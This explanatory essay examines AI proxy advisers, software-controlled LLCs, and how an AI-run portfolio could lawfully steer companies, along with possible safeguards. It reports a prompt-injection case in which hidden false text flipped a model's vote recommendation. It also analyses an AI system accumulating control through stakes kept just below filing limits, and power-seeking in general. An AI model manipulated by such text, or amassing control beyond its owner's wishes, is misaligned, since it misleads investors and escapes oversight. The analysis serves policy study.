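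Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a smaller test in which a political scientist got a closer match. With a carefully written prompt, a Claude model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals. Small changes in the prompt, such as emphasizing "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed the agreement rate, so whoever writes the prompt has some of the power that ISS has now.

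The author also found that people who write proposals can manipulate the model. He had set up another AI system to follow his own views, and it recommended voting against a proposal at Microsoft. It switched to "for" after he added text, hidden from human readers but not from the model, falsely claiming that ISS and the largest fund managers supported the proposal. Newer models often, but not always, detect this trick. A visible passage claiming that big investors cared about the subject also reversed the ISS-style system's advice on a Disney proposal.

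Ordinary chatbots give different advice from proxy advisers in contested board elections. In *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, Estin, Capuano and Fallati asked four chatbots about such elections from 2023 to 2025.

| Source of the recommendation | How often it fully backed management |
|---|---|
| ISS | 56% |
| Glass Lewis | 55% |
| Perplexity | 41% |
| Average of the four chatbots | 37% |
| Gemini | 23% |

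In 38% of the contests, a chatbot changed its answer at least once when Estin and colleagues repeated the question. More than half of the answers cited ISS or Glass Lewis recommendations as a deciding reason, so an investor who replaces ISS with a chatbot may still be following ISS indirectly. Press releases made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited. Estin and colleagues work for a communications firm that could earn money by helping companies write for chatbots, but others should be able to check this finding easily.

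None of these tests shows whether AI votes well. Bakker, Couvert and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *The AI Proxy Advisor*, using machine-learning models trained on company and proposal data instead of a language model. For each close vote, their system predicted how the share price would react if the proposal passed and if it failed, and recommended whichever outcome was better for the price. When the actual outcome matched the recommendation, the company's shares did about one percentage point better over three days.

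Shareholders' decisions matched the system's recommendations in 53% of cases, compared with 50% for Glass Lewis and 28% for ISS. Bakker and colleagues had to infer the two advisers' recommendations from investors' voting records. They also studied only close votes, because the market has already priced in the others. Their results are evidence that software can find value in disputed votes, but they don't cover the great majority of votes.

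### Voting as each saver would

AI could also give savers back some of the votes that fund managers cast for them. Only about 2% of eligible investors had joined Vanguard's early trial of voting choice. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir et al., 2025) proposes giving each saver an AI representative that learns their views and predicts how they would vote. The fund would weight the predictions by how much each saver has invested.

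How a fund combines the predictions can change its vote. Suppose three savers own 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their representatives predict that they would support a proposal with probabilities of 90%, 40% and 40%. The average weighted by ownership is 60%, so a fund that votes with the majority would support the proposal. But if the fund first rounds each prediction to a yes or no, only the first saver counts as a yes, so support is 40% and the fund votes against the proposal.

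Fulay and colleagues hope that representatives could eventually vote as savers would if they had time to study every proposal. That would be hard to check, because the savers have never formed the opinions that the software predicts. Fulay and colleagues also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and that savers may stop paying attention.

### A company with no human in charge

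In all these cases, a human or a human-run firm owns the shares or manages them. An investor could already go further within settled law by putting a trading fortune into a limited liability company (LLC) whose operating agreement requires its manager to buy, sell and vote exactly as an AI system directs. Delaware corporations need human directors, but an LLC doesn't need directors, and its owners, called members, can choose almost any way of making decisions. The LLC would legally own the shares, and the investor would own the LLC.

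The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that a program could control an LLC that has no members. A person forms an LLC as its only member, with an operating agreement that says the LLC will do whatever the program decides. The person then withdraws, and the LLC carries on without members. Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. But Bayern points out that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it isn't on the statute's list of rules that an agreement can't change. The program would then control a company that can own property, make contracts and sue, even though no law has declared the program a person.

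In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that software could lawfully control most types of company in most countries. He argued that such companies would do best at crime and other harmful activities, because they would have no human controller to imprison. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they couldn't tell which ones were run by software alone. If one state banned such companies, they could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to be strict.

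In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer rejects Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes. Some states' statutes also support that reading less than others. Delaware's, for example, generally dissolves an LLC that has lost its last member unless a new one joins. Bayern and others have suggested avoiding this by making two LLCs each other's only member. No court has decided whether either arrangement works. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person, but an LLC is already a legal person, so it's unclear whether those laws would affect an LLC controlled by software.

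A company with no humans would also have trouble in practice buying its first share. An American company generally has to name a person to get a tax number, and banks and brokers normally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. But these rules only require a named person, so someone could sign the forms and then let the software make every decision. This would be easier than Bayern's plan and legally much safer.

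### Whose purpose counts?

Many rules on large shareholders, such as the duty to disclose a stake above 5%, are easy to apply to software because they depend only on numbers. The standard American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The user therefore can't avoid these rules by saying that the software bought the shares.

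Other rules depend on the investor's purpose. Suppose an owner's only instruction to an AI system is to earn the highest long-term return. The system buys 8% of a company, concludes that the company should sell a division, and starts voting against directors who oppose the sale. The owner never thought about influencing control, and the software may not have a purpose in the legal sense.

When a program follows fixed instructions, courts have looked at what the person who gave them knew or intended. US prosecutors won a conviction against the trader Michael Coscia for placing orders he meant to cancel, partly on the testimony of the programmer he had hired to automate the scheme. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017. Singapore's highest court took a similar approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a currency exchange let a program sell at about 250 times the market price.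 The judges asked what the seller's programmer had known to decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, because the program could only do what he had told it to.

That reasoning fits a language model poorly, because its developers don't write its decisions in advance and it can answer the same question differently on different days. The trial judge in the Singapore case suggested that the law might have to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

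Yavar Bathaee's *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) argues that tests of intent may stop working if nobody can explain or foresee what an AI system does. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) proposes solving this by judging AI against objective standards, such as how a reasonable person would have behaved, and holding the people and companies that use it responsible.

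The Schedule 13G test is partly objective because it includes the word "effect". The antitrust exemption for shares bought "solely for the purpose of investment" depends more on what the buyer intended. Even under that exemption, not knowing the system's goals would protect an owner only for a while. If the owner saw the system press for the sale of a division and let it continue, a court could reasonably treat the sale as the owner's own goal.

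The hardest case may be an agreement between two AI systems. If two investors' systems exchange messages and agree to vote the same way, the investors might count as a group even if neither investor knew about the agreement. Until now, courts have looked for coordination between people or the firms they run.

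## How far could an AI-controlled portfolio steer companies lawfully?

Suppose an AI system has made a very large fortune by trading and obeys every law. It decides what to buy, what to sell and how to vote the shares, while a person or company legally owns them. No such portfolio is known to be large enough to matter to the whole market, so this section analyzes what the system could do rather than forecasting what will happen.

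### The price of a piece of every company

All listed American companies were worth a total of $78.7 trillion on September 30, 2026, according to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market*. *Research Quarterly*, published by the American securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, gives the same total and counts 5,541 companies. Buying one percent of every company would therefore cost $787 billion, ignoring any effect the purchases had on prices. Prices have moved since September, and the total includes shares that founders would never sell.

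Very few people could afford even 1%. InternetUA's *Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports that Forbes put Elon Musk's fortune at $890 billion on December 1, 2026, and the combined fortunes of the ten richest people at $2.8 trillion. Most of that money is in companies they founded or run, so they would have to sell those shares to buy others.

Norway's oil fund already owns about this much. Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) values the fund at $2.3 trillion. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* shows that 72% of the fund was in shares in June and 57% of those shares were North American. The North American shares are therefore worth roughly $945 billion, or 1.2% of the American market if the Canadian shares are counted as American.

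The three big index managers hold much more. Equibles' *Top 13F Filers by AUM*, a compilation of quarterly reports to the SEC, lists $5.42 trillion for BlackRock, $5.76 trillion for Vanguard's two units and $2.82 trillion for State Street at the end of March 2026. The whole market was then worth $66.0 trillion, according to SIFMA's *Research Quarterly Equity and Related 1Q26* (2026). These figures imply stakes of about 8%, 9% and 4%. The percentages are approximate, partly because the reports count some shares twice when one fund owns another.

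| Stake in every company | Cost at September prices | Existing holder of a similar size | Decides a vote when support among the other votes is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $787 billion | Norway's oil fund | 49.4% and 50.6% |
| 5% | $3.94 trillion | State Street | 47% and 53% |
| 10% | $7.87 trillion | Vanguard | 43% and 57% |

The last column assumes that investors vote 80% of the shares and that a majority of the votes cast decides. A 1% holder would almost never change a result by voting alone.

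Buying on this scale would also cost more than the table shows, because it would push up share prices. People who sell shares in one company can move their money into similar companies, but a buyer who takes 5% of every company leaves the sellers with nothing similar to buy. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimated in 2021 that each dollar moved into the stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. If so, buying 5% of the market with new money would raise prices by a quarter or more. Other economists dispute the estimate, but even a 1% stake in every company would cost about nine times the $86.2 billion that SpaceX raised when it sold shares to the public in 2026. A trader whose fortune is already in shares would move the market much less, because it could sell shares in some companies to buy shares in others.

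### One controlling stake

A system with $100 billion could buy 51% of a company worth $196 billion at the market price, or of one worth $138 billion if it paid the average takeover premium of 41.6%. It could then choose the board, which would give it more direct power than any other use of the fortune.

The main legal obstacle before the purchase is the poison pill, which the system could get past only by persuading the board or winning an election. It could not win an election at a company whose founder holds most of the votes.

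After the purchase, the main limit is the directors' duty of loyalty, which lets the other shareholders sue if the board runs the company for the portfolio's private benefit. If the portfolio buys out all the other shareholders, this protection largely disappears because none remain to be protected. With $100 billion, the portfolio could buy all of a company worth $71 billion at the same premium. Lenders, employees, customers and regulators could still resist.

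Control of one company can matter far beyond that company if others depend on it, as they might on a chipmaker or a power utility. But an owner who abuses that position is easy to identify, and many of the industries where abuse would matter most have their own regulators.

### Large blocks in one industry

Buying four airlines worth $25 billion each would cost $100 billion, but buying 20% of each would cost $20 billion in total and probably make the portfolio the largest shareholder in all four. If managers care about what their largest shareholder owns, they may compete less without being asked, because it also owns stakes in their rivals. The AI could reinforce this by voting for pay plans that give executives little reason to take customers from other airlines.

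Section 7 of the Clayton Act is the relevant limit, but its exemption for investors may protect a shareholder who doesn't ask the airlines for anything. In the coal case, the states relied partly on the index managers' public promises and membership in climate coalitions. An AI that controlled a portfolio without making such promises or joining such coalitions would leave much less evidence.

An AI controlling a portfolio might leave another kind of evidence, however. Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and a court could order the owner to hand over those records. The records would help only if the owner had kept them and the written reasons matched what actually produced the decision.

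Poison pills and the short-swing profit rule, which applies to stakes above 10%, would probably keep the portfolio's stakes below 20%. The portfolio could stop at 9.9%, and $100 billion would then buy that stake in every company in an industry worth about $1 trillion.

Passengers would pay the higher fares but have no vote in the airlines. They would depend on antitrust officials and on competitors with different owners, since even one such competitor can undo much of the fare increase.

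Blocks of shares in several companies in one industry offer a lot of influence for the money if common ownership weakens competition, but the evidence that it does is mixed.

### Small stakes everywhere

If the system spread its $100 billion across the whole market, it would own 0.13% of each company and have almost no influence. Gaining influence this way would take trillions of dollars. A 4.9% stake in every company, just under the level that triggers a Schedule 13D or 13G filing, would cost $3.86 trillion.

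An AI controlling a portfolio of that size could publish a voting policy and let boards adapt to it, as many did when State Street asked for women directors. It could also announce its votes before meetings to sway other investors, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund seems to do. And it could strengthen activist funds by telling them which kinds of campaign it tends to support, although promising to vote a certain way could legally make it part of a group with them.

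Antitrust notice is a bigger obstacle than the disclosure rules. A 4.9% stake in any company worth more than about $2.7 billion exceeds the $134 million filing threshold, and the exemption for pure investments does not cover a buyer that plans to influence basic business decisions. To steer a thousand large companies, a system would therefore have to file about a thousand notices. Software could prepare them easily, and the law generally allows purchases that don't threaten competition, but every board would know about the planned purchase in advance.

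Investors who own the other 95% of each company could outvote the AI whenever they disagreed with it. Azar and Vives's findings suggest that the AI would also have less reason to want higher fares than an investor who held only airline shares.

### What an AI system would change

Norway's fund and the three index managers are human institutions with stakes like these, and they lack the staff to study each company closely. If an AI system needed $10,000 of computing a year to study a company carefully, covering all 5,541 would cost about $55 million a year, or 0.0014% of a $3.94 trillion portfolio. The system could read every filing, follow every contest and answer every board.

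An AI that could study every company it holds would weaken the usual reason for thinking that a very broad portfolio must be passive. But studying a company is useful only if the conclusions are good, and the best evidence so far, from Bakker and colleagues, covers only close votes. Other investors can buy similar tools, so an early advantage may not last.

A single consistent policy would also give the portfolio influence, since boards can comply with a predictable shareholder before it votes. But a company that knows exactly what the system rewards can write its documents to match, and language models have changed their voting advice because of false text in a proposal. A mistake in the policy would affect thousands of companies in one voting season.

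Several investors might also use the same AI model. Their votes could then align without any agreement between them, and the law might not treat them as a group. Ten unrelated funds with 2% each could have nearly as much influence as one holder with 20%, but none would hold enough to attract attention.

Two other differences come from who owns the money. An index manager earns almost nothing extra when it improves a company, but a portfolio that owns 5% of a $6 billion company for itself gains $3 million if the company's value rises 1%. Like a human billionaire, it also has no clients who might leave and doesn't seek to manage retirement plans for the companies it criticizes.

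An AI-controlled portfolio could last indefinitely, as foundations and sovereign funds can, and such a long horizon can matter a great deal. Suppose a portfolio owns 5% of the market and reinvests everything, while other shareholders spend 2% of their holdings each year. If everyone earns the same return, the portfolio's share of the market grows to about 12% after 50 years. If it also earns one percentage point more than the others each year, its share reaches about 19%. Taxes would slow this growth, and governments would have plenty of time to respond.

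### Can permitted steps add up to dominance?

An AI system could obey every rule for shareholders and still gain a dangerous amount of control over companies. Most of these rules forbid particular acts, such as passing 5% ownership without filing or secretly agreeing on votes. They don't limit how much control an investor can build up through many lawful purchases and votes.

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic defense of judging outcomes by the steps that led to them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he treated rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. His theory of property similarly holds that if people acquire things justly and exchange them freely, the result is just, however unequal. In his example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000 and has wronged nobody.

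On this view, a portfolio that bought all its shares from willing sellers would be entitled to them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1977 that the fans' payments also affect people who never bought a ticket, because great wealth brings power over others. This objection applies even more to shares because they carry votes. Someone who sells a share to the portfolio gets a fair price, but the sale also affects the company's employees and customers, who take no part in it.

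Even a theory built on just steps, like Nozick's, needs some rule about where they lead. Nozick held that nobody may own the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like, and he applied the same limit to someone who buys up the supply from others. He expected free markets to reach this limit only rarely.

American law has a few rules of that kind. Section 7 restricts acquisitions based on their effect on competition, the Schedule 13G test depends on the effect on control, and the airline rule limits the total votes held by foreigners. But each applies to a single company, market or industry. No general American law limits the percentage of all corporate votes that one investor may hold. The argument that following the rules would not prevent dominance is therefore logically correct, but it does not show that dominance is likely. That depends on whether the system would seek control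 and whether anyone could stop it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a reason to expect that some systems would seek control. Money, influence and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system that makes plans may pursue them even if its designers never intended that. Carlsmith argues that such systems could eventually take power from all of humanity. He first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later raised his estimate to above 10%. His definition of the problem does not require the system to break the law. A system told only to earn high returns could lawfully buy control of companies because control is useful, even if its owner did not want that.

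The conclusion depends on the system's goals. A system that reliably cared about its owner's wishes and about leaving other people in charge would turn down control it could lawfully have. A system could obey the law without having these goals, and having them would matter more than any particular rule.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if no single AI system seeks it. In its account, economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need human work to function. If AI replaces most of that work, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies that keep humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't, so the change could continue even if many people disliked it.

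Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps because they own shares, but AI systems make a growing part of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities. An AI-controlled portfolio fits the milder, relative form well. Its human owner might receive all the profits and still understand little about how the companies are run, much like the passive shareholders Berle and Means described in 1932.

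A hostile owner of a company today still needs its engineers and managers, who can resist by objecting, leaking documents or quitting. A company staffed mostly by AI would lose that check, whoever owned its shares. Thousands of separate portfolios, each too small to draw a regulator's attention, could also have the same effect as one large portfolio.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption also matters for shareholder power, because votes work only if exchanges, registries and courts do. A portfolio that damaged those institutions would damage its own control. However, power could still shift slowly while the institutions keep working.

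### The case for giving AI systems property

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked.

Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war is worth 1. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5, and its victim gets 0. If they play once, each side should attack. Now suppose they can trade every year, each year of trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends the trade. After two years, each side has earned 6 from peace, more than the 5 from a surprise attack, and the advantage keeps growing. Salib and Goldstein think property and contract rights make repeated trade possible, because without them an AI system could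 not keep what it earned or rely on a human's promise. They think a right not to be harmed would do little by itself.

According to a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the law already lets corporations and nation-states own property and make contracts, though they, like AI systems, are powerful and not human. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that if AI workers could speed up progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, giving them these rights would help bring about those gains.

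The argument for safety depends on people having something worth trading for. If machines eventually do almost everything better, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, trade with humans could become less valuable, and the reason for peace could weaken. The argument is also about preventing conflict, so it does less to address the worry that an AI system will peacefully buy whatever it wants.

The two concerns are easier to reconcile for shares than for most property, because companies can issue shares without votes. The law could let an AI system own such shares and keep the profits, while only humans elect directors. The system would still have much of the reason to trade peacefully that Salib and Goldstein describe. But it could still influence companies by selling shares or by owning several competitors.

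### What could still stop it

Cost is the most immediate obstacle. Matching Vanguard's position would take around $7 trillion at market prices, and the buying itself would raise share prices. That makes it hard to buy such stakes in every company, but a number of existing fortunes could pay for blocks in a single industry.

Company boards would also defend themselves. A Delaware court struck down Williams's 5% poison pill partly because the company's directors had no particular threat in mind. A board facing a known AI-controlled buyer with a record of taking over other companies could cite a much more specific threat, so courts might accept a tighter limit. But pills offer little protection against a holder that stays at 4.9%.

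Other investors may be the most reliable check on an AI-controlled portfolio. The three index managers hold about 21% of the market and nearly always support existing boards. AI-controlled portfolios that disagree could also cancel out each other's votes, as two large blockholders do. But most other investors will vote with a portfolio that supports changes that raise share prices, even if those changes harm the public.

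Lawmakers can change the rules, and they have broken up lawfully built corporate groups before. In the 1930s, a few holding companies controlled much of America's electricity supply through pyramids of shareholdings. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 forced many of these pyramids to break up. More recently, officials took only a few years to get Vanguard to promise to remain passive and to narrow what large shareholders may say to companies.

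That record suggests that the law wouldn't stand still for decades. But those owners were conspicuous and unpopular, whereas a portfolio that raised returns for pension funds might have many supporters. The companies it controlled could also lobby and spend on elections. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats short-sighted policy as one way people could lose influence.

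Finally, people can remove the system. An owner can withdraw its authority to trade, a broker can freeze the account, and a court can order both. This could take a day, which makes the system easier to replace than any human chief executive. But someone must want to remove it, and the owner is earning money and may have no other way to manage thousands of positions. Removal also leaves the shares with the owner, who can vote them personally or install another system. Removal therefore protects people from a badly behaved AI system but doesn't reduce the concentration of votes.

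### Which safeguards would help?

A law could require every AI-controlled portfolio to have a named human owner who is responsible for what it does. This would cost little and would give courts someone to question, fine or order to stop. It would do little if the owner merely signed forms, so the law would also need to require the owner to understand the system's aims and to step in when it starts pressing companies for changes. The law could judge the owner by what a reasonable person would have noticed, so that ignorance would not be an excuse.

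Limits on total votes would address concentration directly. For example, a portfolio could own any number of shares but vote no more than 5% of any company and no more than 2% of the whole market. Germany capped each Volkswagen shareholder's votes at 20% of the total for decades, until the European Union's highest court ruled against the cap in 2007 because it deterred investors from other countries. A cap should also come with a rule for the remaining shares. If nobody votes them, they count against every merger, so it may be better to vote them in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes.

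It is harder to define whose votes a cap should count together. If the cap applied to each owner, a thousand owners could use the same model without reaching it. Applying it to each model instead could take votes away from unrelated savers. Regulators could start by collecting data on which systems cast which votes, and add a limit for each model only if those votes were very similar. No voting cap would stop a silent shareholder with stakes in four airlines from weakening competition. Preventing that would require a limit on stakes in rivals, such as the one Posner and his co-authors proposed.

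The law could also require a portfolio to disclose its AI voting policy, including its owner's instructions and the model it uses. Researchers could then run the policy on past ballots to see what it favors. But publishing the policy helps companies game it and can increase the portfolio's influence, as Norway's announcements do. Under Vanguard's settlement, by contrast, votes become public only afterward. For a very large AI-controlled portfolio, regulators could receive the full policy in confidence while the public saw the votes after each meeting.

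The most ambitious safeguard is a duty to respect a rule's purpose as well as its wording. American law already comes close to this for large stakes, because an SEC rule treats investors as the owners of shares if they use a contract as part of a scheme to avoid reporting those shares. The trial judge in the CSX case relied on that rule.

A general duty would be much harder to apply, because people disagree about what many rules are for. Congress set the threshold at 5% to spare smaller holders from filing, so an investor who stops at 4.9% of one company is doing what the rule allows, even if it might look like evasion. It is less clear that lawmakers had in mind one investor with 4.9% of every company in the country.

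A workable safeguard might require the AI system to tell its owner and the regulator when a plan depends on many separate stakes that each fall just below a limit. A person would then decide whether the plan could go ahead. Developers could also train systems to avoid such plans unless someone had approved them. This would address the combined effect of individually permitted acts more directly than the other safeguards, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the system was complying.
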